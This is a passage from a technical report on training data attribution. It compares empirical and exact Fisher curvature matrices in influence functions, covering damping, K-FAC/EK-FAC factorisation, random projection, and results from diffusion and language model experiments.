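Large networks usually have more parameters than training examples. In that case it helps to rewrite all N scores for a query at once. Since C = Z^T Z/N + λI, the vector of scores is s = ZC^-1 q. Multiplying out shows that

Z (Z^T Z/N + λI) = (ZZ^T/N + λI) Z.

Moving the two inverses to the opposite sides gives

s = (ZZ^T/N + λI)^-1 Zq = N (ZZ^T + NλI)^-1 Zq.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same link between parameter space and example space in its proofs. Z^T Z/N and ZZ^T/N have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the damping acts on the same spectrum in both forms.

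The right-hand side is N times the solution of a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The regression looks for coefficients w_n that rebuild the query gradient as a weighted sum of training gradients:

minimise ‖q − Σ_n w_n g_n‖² + Nλ Σ_n w_n².

The empirical Fisher score of example n is N w_n. *LoRIF* sums the outer products instead of averaging them, so its scores are the ridge coefficients w_n, apart from its low-rank approximations. The inverse scaling arises because, if we make one training gradient ten times smaller and leave the others unchanged, it needs a coefficient ten times as large to make the same contribution.

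When the query is the loss on training example m, q = g_m. If the training gradients are linearly independent, then as λ goes to zero the regression fits q exactly, with w_m = 1 and every other coefficient zero. Each training example then has a score of N on itself and zero on all the others. Dividing by N, the predicted effect of deleting an example is to raise its own loss by 1, whether the example is memorised, mislabelled or typical.

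The exact Fisher also gives zeros between different training examples when their Jacobians are independent, because a network with enough parameters can change one prediction without changing any other on the training set. The two matrices differ in the score they give an example on itself, which depends on how well the model fits the example under the exact Fisher but not under the empirical Fisher. The exact Fisher's score is N r_n² for squared error with one output, and N(1 − b)/b for a softmax classifier that can move its predictions at each training input independently.

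The result needs a correction at an exact minimum, because the training gradients sum to zero there and so are not linearly independent. If this is the only dependence, the smallest coefficients that rebuild g_m are 1 − 1/N for example m and −1/N for every other example. Every example therefore still has the same score on itself, now N − 1, and a score of −1 on each of the others. An example's scores add up to zero because a small step from a minimum leaves the total training loss unchanged to first order.

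Methods that compress gradients may stay well short of this limit. In one test of LoRIF on GPT-2 small, the compressed gradients had up to about 37,000 dimensions per layer, for 233,000 training examples. With more examples than dimensions, the gradients in a layer cannot all be linearly independent, so the examples' scores do not collapse to a single value.

### Self-influence and mislabelled examples

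The self-influence of a training example is its score on itself, g_n^T C^-1 g_n, and is commonly used to find labelling errors. *DiffInf* (2026), which corrects labels of facial attributes, explains that near the end of training most examples have small gradients, while mislabelled ones keep large gradients and so score highly. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranked the MNIST training images by self-influence, inspected the top 20 by hand, and found that 16 had a wrong or ambiguous label. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) notes that others use the same score to choose which examples to keep when pruning a dataset.

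The empirical Fisher limits this signal because it contains the outer product of every gradient whose self-influence it measures. The matrix C is at least as large in every direction as g_n g_n^T/N + λI, so

g_n^T C^-1 g_n ≤ N ‖g_n‖² / (‖g_n‖² + Nλ) < N.

Under the empirical Fisher, an example's self-influence stays below N however large its gradient grows. The exact Fisher has no such cap, because a wrong label enlarges g_n without changing the matrix. In the two-group regression, the exact Fisher gives a self-influence of 0.1²/0.5 = 0.02 to the measurements of A and 1²/0.5 = 2 to those of B. The empirical Fisher gives 0.01/0.005 = 2 and 1/0.5 = 2, so both groups get the same self-influence.

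The quantity that remains is called leverage in statistics, and it measures how far an example is from the rest of the data. Empirical Fisher self-influence is N times the leverage of the example's gradient. Each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages sum to less than the number of parameters. In a ridge regression with the true curvature, leverage and residual are separate factors. *TICDA* (2026), which attributes predictions to the rows of a table in a model's input, derives a product of leverage and the squared residual. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) also keeps the training residual as a factor separate from the leverage.

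How much the choice of Fisher matters for finding mislabelled examples depends on whether they share features with correctly labelled ones. In the earlier case, 100 examples share the same features and a prediction of 0.99, and one of them has the contradicting label. The two Fisher matrices agree here, and both give the mislabelled example a self-influence of 99 and every other example about 0.01, so a search for labelling errors would succeed with either.

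If each example has its own direction instead, the exact Fisher gives a self-influence of 9N to a mislabelled example with b = 0.1 and about 0.01N to a well-fitted example with b = 0.99. The undamped empirical Fisher gives N to both. If ten copies of the same mislabelled image share one direction, the empirical Fisher gives each copy only N/10, but gives N to a correctly labelled, unusual image. The exact Fisher would give each copy 0.9N and the unusual image 0.01N. A user who looks for labelling errors with the empirical Fisher may therefore get a list of rare examples. Ranking by training loss alone would be a simpler choice, because the loss still depends on the residual.

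### Which examples reach the top of a list

The outliers that Barshan and colleagues found at the top of ordinary influence lists explain a single prediction poorly, but the lists may still correctly predict the effect of deleting a training example. They tested this with logistic regression on MNIST. For each of 100 test images, they deleted the training image with the highest ordinary score and retrained the model, which changed the losses on the training set by a root mean square of 0.879. Deleting the image with the highest relative score had about a tenth of the effect.

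The empirical Fisher and the relative score both reduce the prominence of examples with large gradients, but in the two-group regression the empirical Fisher reduces it too much to substitute for the relative score. The relative score divides by the square root of self-influence, which cancels the residual exactly and leaves the two groups tied.

| Score on the query A + B | Measurement of A | Measurement of B |
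|---|---|---|
| Exact Fisher | 0.2 | 2 |
| Exact Fisher, relative | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Empirical Fisher | 20 | 2 |
| Empirical Fisher, relative | 14.1 | 1.41 |

Dividing the empirical Fisher's scores in the same way does not fix them. All examples here have the same empirical Fisher self-influence, so the division does not change the ranking.

The error matters when someone acts on the list. Suppose a user wants to raise A + B as much as possible by deleting ten examples. With the exact Fisher, the top ten examples are low measurements of B, and deleting them raises A + B by 10/40 = 0.25. With the empirical Fisher, the top ten are low measurements of A, and deleting them raises A + B by only 1/40 = 0.025, although the predicted rise is 2.

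### When down-weighting noisy directions helps

Not everyone who computes influence scores wants to predict the effect of a deletion. Many users want to retrieve training texts that have something specific to do with a query, and for them the empirical Fisher has a better justification. Imagine scoring each training gradient by its dot product with some vector v. A good v responds strongly to the query gradient but weakly to training gradients in general, so we choose it to maximise

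(v · q)² / (v^T F_emp v).

The denominator is the average squared score over the training set. The solution, up to a constant, is v = F_emp^-1 q, which gives the score q^T F_emp^-1 g_n. Engineers use the same construction, the matched filter, to detect a known signal in noise. In the two-group regression, this score favours A because gradients along A are usually small, so a match there is more distinctive. Kunstner and colleagues mention a related 2007 result by Le Roux and colleagues that multiplying a noisy gradient by the inverse of the gradient covariance gives the step most likely to reduce the loss.

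TrackStar relies on this effect. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to trace facts in a language model with 8 billion parameters. Without further correction, searches kept returning texts that matched the wording of the question rather than the fact. The researchers therefore mixed the second moment of the training gradients with that of the query gradients, giving the queries a weight of 90% in one experiment and 99% in another. The inverse of this mixture suppresses whatever all the queries have in common. *Bergson* (2026), a software library that includes TrackStar, calls the mixture a mixed empirical Fisher. With so much weight on the queries, it is hardly an estimate of the training loss's curvature.

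Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of 5,415 facts. They measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always ranks first. They measured influence by training the model for one more step on each retrieved sentence and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Matrix applied to normalised gradients | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
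|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| TrackStar (mixed matrix and optimiser correction) | 0.365 | 0.90 |

The rise in probability surprised Chang and colleagues. Normalisation and the mixed matrix downweight examples that change the model broadly, though one might have expected those examples to affect the answer most. The researchers conclude that the corrections reduce noise overall.

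This supports the favourable reading but doesn't isolate the effect of the empirical Fisher, because the comparison is with using no matrix, and a Monte Carlo Fisher might have produced the same gain. Taking one more training step on an example also differs from removing the example and retraining. Relevance and influence differed even within this experiment. Sentences that Wikipedia annotations mark as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, less than the examples TrackStar chose.

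Other comparisons are consistent with one method being better at retrieval and another at predicting the effect of removing training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues found TrackStar best at retrieving sentences related to a fact, though K-FAC was close behind and did better on all four grammatical phenomena they tested. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports correlations with a leave-one-out reference of 0.52 for TrackStar and 0.68 for EK-FAC in its first setting. But TrackStar and EK-FAC also differ in normalisation, compression and layer structure, so the choice of labels may explain only part of the gap.

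## Effects of damping and layer-wise factorisation

Methods for large networks add damping and either approximate the Fisher matrix layer by layer or compress the gradients, so they never invert the full, undamped matrix. These steps can hide, remove or reintroduce the difference between the empirical and the exact Fisher.

### Damping in the two-group regression

In the two-group regression, the empirical Fisher has an eigenvalue of 0.005 for A and 0.5 for B, while the exact Fisher has 0.5 for both. The table shows how damping changes the scores on the query A + B.

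| λ | Empirical Fisher, A | Empirical Fisher, B | Exact Fisher, A | Exact Fisher, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 1.98 | 0.198 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.182 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.198 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.018 | 0.182 |

The empirical Fisher gives the two groups equal scores at λ = 0.05 and ranks them correctly at larger values. The ratio of their scores recovers more slowly, and at λ = 0.5 it is still about five to one instead of the correct ten to one. The exact Fisher gives ten to one at every λ.

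Suppose a direction has curvature h in the exact Fisher and a smaller curvature h' in the empirical one. With damping λ, the empirical Fisher gives the direction (h + λ)/(h' + λ) times the weight that the exact Fisher gives it, a ratio of at most 1 + h/λ. Damping as large as h therefore limits the error to a factor of two, but it also halves the direction's weight under the exact Fisher compared with no damping.

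Heavy damping works in this example only because A and B have the same true curvature, so a plain dot product of gradients ranks them correctly. Suppose instead that there are 10 measurements of A and 90 of B, all at a distance of 1 from their mean. The two Fisher matrices now agree, with eigenvalues of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Deleting a measurement of A has about ten times the effect of deleting one of B, because A's mean is estimated from fewer measurements. The ratio of the scores is 9 without damping, falls to 1.7 at λ = 1, and approaches 1 as λ grows.

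Experiments on real networks also show that discarding curvature makes influence estimates less accurate. Grosse and colleagues found that both EK-FAC and the iterative solver LiSSA matched the proximal Bregman response function better than gradient dot products did, on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. Wang and colleagues restricted influence scores on MNIST and FashionMNIST to directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The LDS was lower when they kept only high-curvature directions. Heavy damping keeps the low-curvature directions but removes the extra weight that makes them matter to the scores.

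An iterative solver can also add damping that the user did not choose. Wang and colleagues show that stopping LiSSA's series after J steps of size α roughly amounts to raising λ by 1/(αJ). With α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, this adds 0.1, which would put the two groups above in the right order even if the user set λ to zero.

### Why the same λ is not the same damping

The empirical Fisher shrinks faster than the exact Fisher as a classifier fits its training labels, so a fixed λ damps it more and more heavily. The table shows this for a two-class example with λ = 0.001.

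| Probability of the observed label | Exact weight | λ ÷ exact weight | Empirical weight | λ ÷ empirical weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

At a probability of 0.99, this λ barely changes the exact Fisher but dominates the empirical one. Using the same λ for both would then mostly compare a curvature correction with no correction.

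*Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, gives the inverse of an empirical Fisher built from a single gradient g with damping λ. This inverse scales the component of a vector along g by 1/(λ + ‖g‖²) and components orthogonal to g by 1/λ. When ‖g‖² is far below λ, the two factors are nearly equal and the Fisher has no practical effect. The study tested λ = 0.1, 1 and 10 on three simulated control tasks. Small values could make updates noisy, large values slowed learning, and a moderate value worked best on average.

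One remedy is to scale λ with the matrix, as Grosse and colleagues do by setting it to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. If the empirical Fisher is c times the exact Fisher throughout a layer, λ is also c times as large, so the layer's scores are all divided by c and their order stays the same. But an example's total score is a sum over layers, so if c differs between layers, the layers with the smallest c contribute too much.

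This rule does not correct the ranking in the two-group regression. If A and B are in the same layer, the average eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher is 0.2525 and λ is about 0.025. The scores are then 3.3 for A and 1.9 for B, which is still the wrong order. If A and B are in different layers, λ is 0.0005 for A and 0.05 for B, and the scores are 18.2 and 1.82, the same incorrect ratio as without damping.

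The average also includes any zero eigenvalues. If 1,000 of a layer's million eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are zero, the rule sets λ to only 0.0001.

Other methods use a fixed damping value. Mlodozeniec and colleagues took 10^-8 as their default for K-FAC, following earlier work. For TRAK, which combines an empirical Fisher with randomly compressed gradients, they used 10^-9, the smallest numerically stable value, because TRAK's developers recommend no damping. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also point out that TRAK's code adds λ to the sum of the outer products instead of the average. With 5,000 training examples, a λ of 1 in that code corresponds to 0.0002 in this report's notation.

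*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* reports that raising the damping term λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in one test with a conjugate gradient solver. As λ grew, the LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell. The best hyperparameters varied between datasets and models.

### K-FAC step by step

K-FAC approximates the curvature of one layer at a time and ignores curvature between layers. Take a layer that multiplies an input vector a_n by a weight matrix with P rows and M columns. Let s_n be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the weights is then the matrix s_n a_n^T. Flattened into a vector it is the Kronecker product a_n ⊗ s_n, which contains every product of an entry of a_n with an entry of s_n. K-FAC proceeds as follows:

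1. Run each training input forward and average the outer products of the layer's inputs. This gives the activation factor, K_a = (1/N) Σ_n a_n a_n^T.
2. Choose a label for each input, either sampled or observed, and run a backward pass from it.
3. Average the outer products of the gradients at the layer's output. This gives the output-gradient factor, K_s = (1/N) Σ_n s_n s_n^T.
4. Use K_a ⊗ K_s as the curvature matrix for the layer.

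The correct matrix for the layer is the average of (a_n a_n^T) ⊗ (s_n s_n^T). K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages, K_a ⊗ K_s, which is exact only if the two outer products are uncorrelated across examples. This makes the inverse simple to apply. If V is the query gradient for the layer, arranged as a P × M matrix, applying the inverse gives K_s^-1 V K_a^-1. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two factors have two million entries in total, compared with 10^12 for the full matrix.

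EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this approximation but measures the curvature along them again:

1. Compute the eigenvectors of K_a and K_s, and collect them as the columns of Q_a and Q_s.
2. Go through the data again and rotate each weight gradient into this basis, which gives Q_s^T (s_n a_n^T) Q_a.
3. Square each entry of the rotated gradient and average over examples. The results are the corrected eigenvalues Λ_ij.
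4. To apply the damped inverse to a query gradient, rotate it in the same way, divide each entry by Λ_ij + λ, and rotate it back.

K-FAC first uses the label in step 2, so the activation factor is the same under both estimates. This holds even in a language model, where the input is the real text whether the labels are real or sampled tokens. The output-gradient factor, its eigenvectors and the corrected eigenvalues can all differ.

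Hong and colleagues measured how much the eigenvalue correction matters in their small networks. In the eight-layer network, dropping the correction, which turns EK-FAC into K-FAC, accounted for 60% of the total error in approximating the Hessian after 10 epochs and 41% after 1,000. Its share of the total fall in LDS rose from 18% to 39% over the same period. The correction does not fix the eigenvectors, which matched the true ones less well in deeper networks. It also does not restore the curvature between layers, whose removal accounted for 47% of the fall in LDS after 1,000 epochs.

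### How factorisation narrows the gap

The two-group regression is a single layer with weights A and B and one output. Its input is (1, 0) for a measurement of A and (0, 1) for a measurement of B. The activation factor has 0.5 for each, and because there is only one output, K_s is a single number. With the exact Fisher it is 1. With observed labels it is the average squared residual, (0.1² + 1²)/2 = 0.505. K-FAC therefore gives both directions a curvature of 0.2525, and the scores are

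A: 0.1/0.2525 = 0.40

B: 1/0.2525 = 3.96.

These scores are about twice the exact Fisher's, but their ratio of ten to one is correct. K-FAC averages the small residuals of A with the large ones of B, which removes the error that caused the wrong ranking. In any layer with one output, switching between observed and sampled labels changes the K-FAC matrix only by a constant factor. With more outputs, K_s can also differ in direction.

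EK-FAC can undo this repair. If its eigenvectors lie along A and B, the corrected eigenvalues are the average squared gradients in those directions, 0.005 and 0.5, and the wrong ranking returns in full. (With exactly 50 measurements of each, any pair of perpendicular directions would do as eigenvectors, but one extra measurement of A is enough to determine them.) A closer approximation to the empirical Fisher therefore does not always give better influence scores. This need not happen in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the eigenvalue correction improved results in their diffusion models with either kind of label.

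Factorisation also raises the rank, because the rank of a Kronecker product is the product of its factors' ranks. With 1,000 training examples and a layer of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the empirical Fisher has at most 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues out of a million, while in K-FAC all million can be non-zero. K-FAC pairs each example's input with every example's output gradient, so the matrix includes a_1 ⊗ s_2 and a_2 ⊗ s_1 as well as a_1 ⊗ s_1 and a_2 ⊗ s_2.

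Low rank causes a different problem for each estimate. A direction with no curvature gets a weight of 1/λ, which affects a score only if both gradients have a component along that direction. When the empirical Fisher includes every training example, no training gradient has such a component, but self-influence is nearly the same for every example whose gradient has a direction that no other example shares. The pseudo-gradients of a Monte Carlo (MC) Fisher may span different directions from the training gradients, so training gradients can have components along its zero-curvature directions, and the 1/λ weight can then affect scores.

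K-FAC reduces both problems. Without damping, an example's self-influence in one layer becomes

(a_n^T K_a^-1 a_n) × (s_n^T K_s^-1 s_n).

The second part compares the example's output gradient with those of all other examples, whatever their inputs, so a mislabelled example with an unusual input can still stand out because its gradient is large. Each part can be as large as N, so the product can exceed the full empirical Fisher's limit of N. In the two-group regression, self-influence under K-FAC with observed labels is 0.04 for A and 3.96 for B, a ratio of 1 to 100, as with the exact Fisher.

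Averaging also helps the MC Fisher, since K_s pools the sampled labels from all inputs instead of only those that share a direction. The corrected eigenvalues lose some of this benefit because each averages squared gradients along one direction. EK-FAC also needs draws for both stages. In one comparison, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used 125 draws per example for the eigenvectors and 125 for the eigenvalues, so that EK-FAC took about as long as K-FAC with 250.

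### Expand and reduce for shared weights

A language model applies the same weight matrix at every token, and a convolutional network applies it at every location in an image. The weight gradient for a text of T tokens is therefore a sum, Σ_t s_t a_t^T, and no longer a single product. There are two ways to build the factors. Apart from constants, and with sums over texts n and positions t, they are:

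| Variant | Activation factor | Output-gradient factor |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Σ_n Σ_t a_nt a_nt^T | Σ_n Σ_t s_nt s_nt^T |
| Reduce | Σ_n (Σ_t a_nt)(Σ_t a_nt)^T | Σ_n (Σ_t s_nt)(Σ_t s_nt)^T |

Expand treats each position as a separate example, while reduce sums over positions before taking outer products. For deep linear networks with squared error, expand gives the exact curvature within each layer if every position has its own loss. Under the same assumptions, reduce is exact if the network pools the positions before computing a single loss. Next-token prediction has a loss at every position, which favours expand.

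The variants also differ in rank. With 100 texts of 1,000 tokens, each factor is built from 100,000 outer products under expand and only 100 under reduce. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, expand can reach the full rank of a million, but reduce cannot exceed 100 × 100 = 10,000.

With observed labels, the choice between expand and reduce can change the curvature estimate. In the earlier example of a text with 100 identical positions, both variants give the correct average curvature of 21 with sampled labels. With observed labels, the empirical Fisher is 9 under expand, which is too small by a factor of 2.3, and 900 under reduce, which is too large by a factor of 43. The two differ because only reduce includes the cross-token terms.

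In diffusion models, each training gradient is an average over many noise levels and noise samples. To apply the expand variant to the empirical Fisher, Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to move these averages outside the outer product. The result differs from the MC version only in its targets, and it no longer has the low rank of the original empirical Fisher. The reduce variant keeps the averages inside the outer product, so the low-rank problem remains.

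Grosse and colleagues compute the two factors and their eigenvectors as if all tokens were independent, but compute the corrected eigenvalues from pseudo-gradients summed over each text. The sum matters because the contributions from different positions can be correlated. The curvature of a text with T tokens would be T times that of one token if the contributions were independent, and T² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues expect the multiplier to be closer to T for directions related to grammar and closer to T² for directions related to a text's topic. Sampling labels does not remove these correlations, because the loss at one token also contributes gradients through the layer's uses at earlier tokens.

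If this procedure uses observed labels, the corrected eigenvalues reintroduce the cross-token terms. In the example above, the curvature would again be 900 instead of 21, even though the factors treat the tokens separately.

### Random projection and rank

Many attribution methods compress gradients instead of factorising the matrix. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix Φ with k rows, where k is much smaller than the number of parameters, and compute scores from the compressed gradients:

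(Φq)^T (ΦFΦ^T + λI)^-1 (Φg_n)

where F is whichever Fisher matrix the method uses.

If k is below N, the compressed empirical Fisher can have full rank, but without damping the projection does not preserve all influence scores unless k is large enough. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that undamped projection preserves all scores between gradients in the range of F only if k is at least the rank of F, which is typically about N for the empirical Fisher of a large network. With a smaller k, the projection merges some directions of F, and no guarantee on the relative error is possible. This is less of a problem for the empirical Fisher, because its undamped scores may be uninformative anyway.

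Damping relaxes the requirement. The necessary k then depends on the effective dimension,

d_λ = Σ_j h_j/(h_j + λ),

where h_j are the eigenvalues of F. Each eigenvalue well above λ counts as about 1, and those far below it count for almost nothing. If 100 eigenvalues equal 1 and another 9,900 equal 0.001, the rank is 10,000, but at λ = 0.1 the effective dimension is only about 189. The empirical Fisher of a well-fitted classifier has a low effective dimension at a fixed λ, which makes it easy to compress. But the reason is that λ has already replaced most of its curvature.

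Projecting the query gradient adds another source of error. This gradient usually has a component outside the range of the empirical Fisher. The component has no effect on the true scores of the training examples, but after projection it is no longer perpendicular to the training gradients, so it affects the scores. Hu and colleagues show that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and their bound on it grows as λ falls.

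These results help explain why TRAK's LDS sometimes falls when k rises. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* found that the cause was insufficient damping. At k = 8,192, TRAK did poorly with a small λ, but with a well-chosen λ it scored better than at smaller k. The paper suggests that a larger k brings the compressed Fisher closer to singular. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used k = 32,768 for TRAK because smaller values gave significantly worse results. One of their datasets had only 5,000 images, so at least 27,768 of the compressed matrix's eigenvalues were zero.

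Projection can also follow the layer structure. Sindlinger et al. and *LoRIF* compress each layer's gradient matrix from both sides, with one small random matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs. Compressing a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs to 64 × 64 this way takes 128,000 random numbers instead of about four billion. Unlike K-FAC, this compression does not average the curvature. LoRIF still sums the gradients over all tokens of a text and takes one outer product per text, so its matrix keeps the cross-token terms from the observed labels.

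LoRIF then keeps only the r leading directions of the compressed matrix and treats the curvature in all others as zero. Training gradients have components in the discarded directions, and these contribute to the scores with weight 1/λ. With r = 0, the scores depend only on the dot product of the gradients, and the choice between observed and sampled labels no longer affects the curvature matrix.

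## Experiments on attribution quality

In two experiments, researchers computed influence scores with both the empirical Fisher and the Monte Carlo (MC) Fisher, keeping the rest of the method the same. In diffusion models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that scores from the MC Fisher predicted the effects of retraining slightly better than scores from the empirical Fisher. In a small language model, Dai, Zhou and colleagues found in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) that the two sets of scores ranked the training sentences almost identically. Other experiments vary a different part of the method, so they give only indirect evidence about which Fisher to use.

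### Observed and sampled targets in diffusion models

In a diffusion model, the noise added to the image serves as the label. The empirical Fisher uses this noise, while the MC Fisher uses noise sampled from the model.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the empirical Fisher and the Monte Carlo Fisher on CIFAR-2, a set of 2,500 car images and 2,500 horse images. They trained a network with 38 million parameters, generated new images with it, and retrained it on random halves of the training set. They used seven versions of the curvature matrix to predict how the loss on a generated image would differ between networks retrained on different halves. All seven used the same trained network, the same retraining runs, and 250 random draws per training image.

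The table gives the linear datamodelling score (LDS) of each version at its best damping value. The numbers in parentheses are for a fixed default of λ = 10^-8.

| Factorisation | Observed targets (empirical Fisher) | Sampled targets (MC Fisher) |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, expand | 0.252 (0.248) | 0.267 (0.262) |
| K-FAC, expand | 0.176 (0.176) | 0.206 (0.204) |
| EK-FAC, reduce | Not tested | 0.188 (0.186) |
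| K-FAC, reduce | 0.062 (0.006) | 0.075 (0.068) |

Sampled targets did slightly better in all three pairs. The standard error of each score is between 0.007 and 0.009. If the errors were independent, the gap of 0.015 under EK-FAC would be 1.2 times its standard error, and the gap of 0.030 under K-FAC would be 2.4 times. But all versions were scored on predicting the same changes for the same images, so the gaps are probably less uncertain than this.

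The choice of targets mattered less than the other choices in the table. With sampled targets, adding the eigenvalue correction to K-FAC raised the expand score by 0.061, and K-FAC scored 0.131 higher with expand than with reduce. Switching K-FAC from sampled to observed targets lowered its score by less than either of these differences.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not find the small gap surprising, because under expand the two matrices differ only in the distribution of the targets. Expand also avoids the low rank of the usual empirical Fisher, while reduce does not. With observed targets, reduce had the lowest score in the table, and its LDS was almost zero at the default damping. The empirical Fisher's poor reputation in diffusion models may therefore be partly due to its low rank rather than its use of observed targets.

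The matrices in this experiment need not be proportional. Noise is hard to predict in an almost clean image and easy in an almost pure-noise one, so observed targets give extra weight to the almost clean images. In the two-group regression, uneven residuals of this kind reversed the ranking under EK-FAC, while K-FAC averaged them out. The diffusion results show no such pattern. The gap was smaller under EK-FAC than under K-FAC, but the difference between the gaps is within the error.

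The damping sweeps rule out the choice of λ as an explanation for the gaps. The same λ can damp the empirical Fisher far more heavily than the exact one, so a comparison at a single value could favour either matrix. Mlodozeniec and colleagues varied λ from 10^-10 to 10^-2 and found that any sufficiently small value worked reasonably well for their method. Under expand, the gaps of 0.014 and 0.028 at the default damping are almost the same as those at the best damping.

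This evidence comes from one dataset of 5,000 images and a squared-error loss. It doesn't cover classifiers or language models that assign probabilities near 1 to their training labels, the setting where the empirical Fisher should differ most from the exact Fisher.

### What the gap to TRAK measures

The same study contains a much larger gap that a reader could mistake for the effect of the labels. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines random projection with an empirical Fisher. D-TRAK, by Zheng and colleagues, changes TRAK's loss and achieves a higher LDS on diffusion models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared both methods with EK-FAC using sampled targets on CIFAR-2, the full CIFAR-10 training set and ArtBench, a collection of paintings in ten styles. The numbers in parentheses are again for default damping.

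| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.103 (0.013) | 0.089 (0.052) | 0.098 (0.075) |
| D-TRAK | 0.209 (0.001) | 0.154 (0.009) | 0.138 (0.010) |
| EK-FAC with sampled targets | 0.267 (0.262) | 0.226 (0.204) | 0.169 (0.160) |
| One actual retraining run | 0.503 | 0.412 | 0.213 |

The last row comes from retraining a single model on each subset and using its loss as the prediction. Its LDS is well below 1 because two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differ. An LDS of 0.267 is about half of what one retraining run achieves.

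On CIFAR-2, EK-FAC with sampled targets beats TRAK by 0.164, eleven times the difference from changing only the targets. In the first table, EK-FAC with observed targets scored 0.252, so a user could get 91% of the improvement over TRAK without sampling any targets.

TRAK and EK-FAC also differ in several other ways. TRAK projects gradients, while EK-FAC factorises the matrix of each layer, and TRAK's matrix keeps the low rank that the expand variant removes. For 200 queries on CIFAR-2, computing the scores on one GPU took about four hours with EK-FAC and about one hour and 40 minutes with TRAK. None of these experiments used TRAK with sampled targets, so they don't rule out that sampling would help more in a projected matrix than in a factorised one.

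The comparison at the best damping also makes TRAK look better than it would in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues swept its λ over 14 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-2, because small values often made the method fail completely. A sweep like this requires an LDS benchmark, which means retraining the model many times, and a user who could do that would have less need for influence functions.

### What D-TRAK's altered targets show

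D-TRAK replaces the real noise with zeros in both the training loss and the query. This changes the output-level gradient from 2(u − η) to 2u, where u is the predicted noise and η is the real noise. D-TRAK doubled TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2, even though its loss doesn't measure prediction error and no derivation suggests that it should improve influence scores.

One possible reason is that using zeros as targets also changes the curvature matrix, which can happen only with an empirical Fisher. Where the network predicts the noise well, u − η is close to zero, but u is about as long as the noise. With zeros as targets, the weight of a prediction in the matrix therefore no longer vanishes as the fit improves, which removes one of the main faults of the empirical Fisher. But the altered loss also changes the query and training gradients, and the table cannot separate these effects.

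D-TRAK also shows that a higher LDS does not prove that a method uses the right matrix. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that its developers chose the changes because they raised the LDS. Their own method also scored higher with the wrong query gradient when they tried to predict changes in the evidence lower bound, which approximates how probable the model considers an image. On CIFAR-2, the LDS was 0.136 when q was the gradient of this bound and 0.271 when q was the gradient of the ordinary training loss. This increase was nine times as large as the increase from switching from observed to sampled targets under EK-FAC.

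In a second test, Mlodozeniec and colleagues took each generated image, deleted the 10% of CIFAR-2 training images that a method scored highest for it, and retrained. The loss on the generated image rose by 0.0044 with EK-FAC, 0.0037 with D-TRAK and 0.0031 with TRAK, compared with 0.0022 after deleting random images. The standard errors are 0.0005 to 0.0006, so the order of the three methods is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the difference between EK-FAC and D-TRAK was smaller than the standard errors. The test did not include EK-FAC with observed targets.

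### Two rankings of the same sentences

Dai and colleagues compared the two matrices as a side check in a study that looked for sentences that teach a language model a grammatical rule without containing an example of it. They trained five Transformers with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence for 15 grammatical phenomena. The query measured how strongly the model preferred the correct sentence in pairs that differ in one grammatical detail.

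The main study used EK-FAC with the observed next tokens, so its matrix was an empirical Fisher. The researchers set the damping to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue, following Grosse and colleagues, and ranked sentences by Barshan and colleagues' relative score.

Dai and colleagues ran the check on a similar model published by another group and tested one phenomenon, determiner-noun agreement (as in "this product" and "these products"). They fitted EK-FAC on 8,192 sentences, once with observed tokens and once with tokens sampled from the model, and scored 500,000 sentences with each version. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.998, and the two lists of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences shared 97% of their entries. Dai and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokens does not materially affect their study, because they use only the ranking of the sentences,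 not the size of the scores.

This conclusion is reasonable for their purpose, but the check was easier than the main study. The top 60,000 sentences were 12% of the sample but are only 2.5% of the full corpus, and a list covering a smaller share of the sentences is more sensitive to small changes in score. If the two sets of scores were jointly normal with this rank correlation, the lists would share about 96% of their sentences at the 12% cut-off, close to the 97% observed, and about 94% at the 2.5% cut-off.

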